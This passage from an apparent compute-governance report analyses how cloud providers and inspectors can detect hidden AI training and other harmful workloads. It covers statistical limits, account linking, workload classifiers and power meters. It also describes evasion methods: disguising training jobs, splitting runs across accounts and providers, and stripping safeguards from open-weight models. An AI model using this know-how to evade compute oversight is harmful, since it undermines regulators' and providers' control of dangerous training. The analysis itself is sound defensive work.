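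*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) examines the case where Willie is unsure how strong the background noise is. Earlier work had found that Alice could then send at a steady rate undetected, but it assumed the noise level that was worst for Willie. The 2016 paper averages over all the possible levels instead. If the noise could be anywhere from 21 percent below its nominal power to 26 percent above, the earlier approach would allow a hidden signal with 46 percent of the nominal noise power. The 2016 formula allows about 4 percent if Willie's two error rates must add up to at least 0.9 on average. Uncertainty about the baseline still helps the evader, but much less than the earlier work implied.

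The calculation also assumes that each day's usage is independent of other days' usage, but busy periods tended to follow each other on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied. If usage on consecutive days had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each additional day between them, the limit for 100 days would rise from 20,000 to about 35,000 hours.

A provider can lower the limit by explaining more of the variation. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* that the amount Alice can hide depends on the noise left after Willie subtracts everything he can predict. A provider that mistook the larger customer's weekly cycle for random variation would use a standard deviation of 3,300 hours and set its 100-day limit at 66,000 hours instead of 20,000. Ahmadi and colleagues also found that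 Alice can hide the most during the most erratic periods, so a provider should try to explain those first.

Someone could also increase the noise on purpose. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists conditions that let Alice exceed the square-root limit, including a helper who adds random interference. A provider should therefore treat a lasting rise in the variability of a customer's usage as a change in its own right, even if average usage stays the same.

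The limit applies only to work added on top of normal usage, so its most serious gap is harmful work that replaces legitimate work hour for hour.

### Spreading work over accounts

Suppose 100 separate customers of this size were secretly working together. If the provider tested each one alone, they could add 2 million GPU-hours in 100 days before reaching their individual limits. If the provider linked the accounts and tested their combined usage, the limit would be

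2 × 1,000 × √100 × √100 = 200,000 GPU-hours.

Linking the accounts cuts the amount a customer can hide to a tenth, if ordinary usage varies independently across the accounts. This is why Anthropic's ability to link the accounts in the distillation campaigns mattered.

Hiding harmful work is also expensive for a customer without a real business. To hide 20,000 GPU-hours in 100 days, the larger customer needs a million hours of ordinary usage, which would cost $5 million at $5 an hour. A company with real clients already pays for that usage, so an established customer that turns to harmful work can hide it much more cheaply than a front company can.

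### Detecting disguised training

When a customer tries to make training look like other work, the provider has to rely on workload classification. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier against 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. They left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data to see how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise.

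| Test | Correctly identified as training |
|---|---|
| New disguises, when the evader had not studied the classifier | 95.2 percent on average |
| All new disguises, including those designed with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2 percent on average |
| New disguises for training on several GPUs | At least 99.6 percent |
| New disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43 to 87 percent |
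| Disguises already in the classifier's training data | 100 percent |

The classifier had to be trained on disguised work, because a version trained only on ordinary work missed one of the disguises completely. A provider would have to keep looking for new disguises and retraining its classifier, much as banks and card companies keep updating their fraud detectors.

The lowest rate, 43 percent, was for small adjustments to an existing model. Large jobs were easier to recognise because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data, which gives the classifier more evidence.

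Rahman and Tajdari compare an evader who knows the classifier to a developer who has infiltrated the regulator and stolen it. But they also released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so a provider that used it unchanged could face such an evader without any theft. Training a private version would be safer.

All these rates depend on counters that nobody can falsify. Rahman and Tajdari say that if the monitored company owns the machines, the inspector needs tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and proof that the approved monitoring software is running. They did not test evaders who write their own low-level GPU code, so the rates could be lower against more skilled evaders.

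Some disguises also left evidence outside the GPU. On one desktop computer, several of them raised the power used by the rest of the machine to 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter at the wall socket recorded this increase, which did not appear in the GPU's counters.

### What a power meter can rule out

An inspector who distrusts the machine's own counters can measure its electricity use with an external meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computation the meter would miss if the operator tried to hide it. They assumed that nobody could tamper with the meter and that the operator really ran the declared work.

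Every operation uses energy, so a total energy reading seems to limit the amount of work. The difficulty is that the energy for each operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, operations in one common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. The inspector has to allow for the high figure, even if the declared work used less. The possible hidden work is therefore at most

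(energy the declared work might have used − energy it did use) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The chip's idle power is uncertain, ranging from about 60 to 101 watts after allowing for measurement error, which gives a customer more room to hide work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues expressed hidden work as a share of the operations the chip could perform in the declared number format. In the worst case, the meter's readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the chip performs operations faster in simpler formats. In tests, they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity while keeping the energy reading consistent with honest use. The true worst case for that chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

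More information narrows the range. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most hidden work possible, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The energy reading and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from repeating it on the inspector's own chips | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
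| The chip was never in its cold, unused state | 0.059 |

The improvement to 0.34 also requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for this is ready to deploy. Without knowing the clock speed, repeating the declared work would leave the figure at about 1. The last two rows rest on assumptions about what the operator is hiding, and a determined operator might violate them.

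Even at 0.059, the hidden work in a data centre with 10,000 such chips could equal the full output of 590 of them, if the figure held at that scale. But the measurements came from one chip model, tested one chip at a time, and the researchers have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre. They also used the chip's built-in energy counter in place of an outside meter, which would have its own errors.

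A cloud provider depends less on such a meter, because the chip-hours on its bills already cap the work a customer can do there.

### Training split across providers

A developer that wants to avoid a legal threshold could divide one large training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think a single provider could detect a run split among its own data centres fairly easily. Combining records from different providers is much harder. They add that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity.

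Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to put the pieces together.

1. Each provider estimates a job's total operations, its speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data.
2. It labels the job "training" if all three figures pass set thresholds, or if the customer says it is training. If only some pass, it labels the job "potentially training".
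3. Providers share information about these jobs with one another or a central body, using a code for each customer instead of a name.
4. Software adds up a customer's jobs that run one after another, and those that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data.
5. If the combined operations or speed pass a second threshold, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist suggest 10<sup>24</sup> operations as the first threshold when the legal limit is 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer would then have to split a job of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into at least 100 pieces to keep each one below the threshold. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, 10<sup>24</sup> operations take about 280,000 chip-hours, so the translation company would stay below the threshold even in the month when its use jumped from 1,000 GPU-hours to 12,000.

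Seferis and Fist argue that disguises can add activity to a training job but can't remove the computing it needs. They accept many false alerts because very few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors would have few customers to check. That reason for accepting false alerts would not apply to a provider with 100,000 ordinary customers.

Their case is theoretical, and they say it could fail if separate groups of machines could train parts of a large model with almost no communication, because the software would then have little need to connect the groups. Experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion weights. They expect the remaining traffic to be visible for the largest models, partly because ordinary training jobs have little need to exchange data with the outside world.

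The more immediate obstacle is data sharing, which Seferis and Fist describe as only partly in place. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in June that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The scheme would also need cooperation between countries, since a developer could put some of the pieces abroad.

### Harm that needs little computing

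Many harmful uses would never approach any of these thresholds. The table compares hypothetical examples with the translation company's normal month of 1,000 GPU-hours, 20 terabytes of storage or 65 million output tokens.

| Harmful use | Assumed size | Share of normal usage |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing one journalist's calls | 60 hours of speech a month, or 1.2 GPU-hours | 0.12 percent |
| Keeping a list of a million dissidents | 1 kilobyte each, or 1 gigabyte | 0.005 percent |
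| Writing 10,000 fraudulent messages | 200 tokens each, or 2 million tokens | 3 percent |
| Asking for help with a weapon | One conversation of 5,000 tokens | 0.008 percent |

Lowering the alert threshold would not help. If the company's daily GPU use normally varies by 10 percent, the journalist's calls would raise it by about 0.012 standard deviations. With one false alert every 931 days, Lorden's formula gives a minimum detection time of

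ln(931) ÷ (0.012² ÷ 2) ≈ 95,000 days,

or about 260 years.

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, is another low-volume risk. Seferis and Fist cite research showing that this can be cheap, and say their scheme would miss it. The developer has already done the expensive training, so a small job is enough to make the model dangerous. Rahman and Tajdari found small jobs of this general type the hardest to detect.

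A provider has to look for such uses in other ways, such as identity checks, complaints from victims or software that reads prompts.

### Whether the defender or the evader has the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage because training requires a certain amount of computation, and disguising it requires more. This is persuasive for the largest training runs. Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 70 million chip-hours. At the square-root limit, the larger customer would need more than three million years to hide that many. Even if the run were split among 100 such customers that the provider had failed to link, hiding it would take over 300 years.

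Disguising a large training run with decoy work would be extremely expensive. If only a tenth of the rented time went to training, a $350 million run would cost $3.5 billion. But the same tenfold increase would raise the cost of a $500 job to only $5,000, which many criminals could afford. The expense of decoy work therefore protects mainly against harm that needs a lot of computing.

The defender's advantage can also shrink over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a developer has demonstrated an AI capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper, so more people have a reason to try. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would shrink to

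10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

which is barely above their threshold for examining a single job. They recommend revising the thresholds regularly, but each reduction would bring in more legitimate customers and more false alerts.

Mass surveillance falls between these extremes, and how visible it is depends heavily on the customer's size. If one GPU-hour can transcribe 50 hours of speech, the 20,000 GPU-hours that the larger customer could add in 100 days would cover a million hours of calls. The translation company uses only about 3,300 GPU-hours in that time, so the same work would increase its usage sevenfold.
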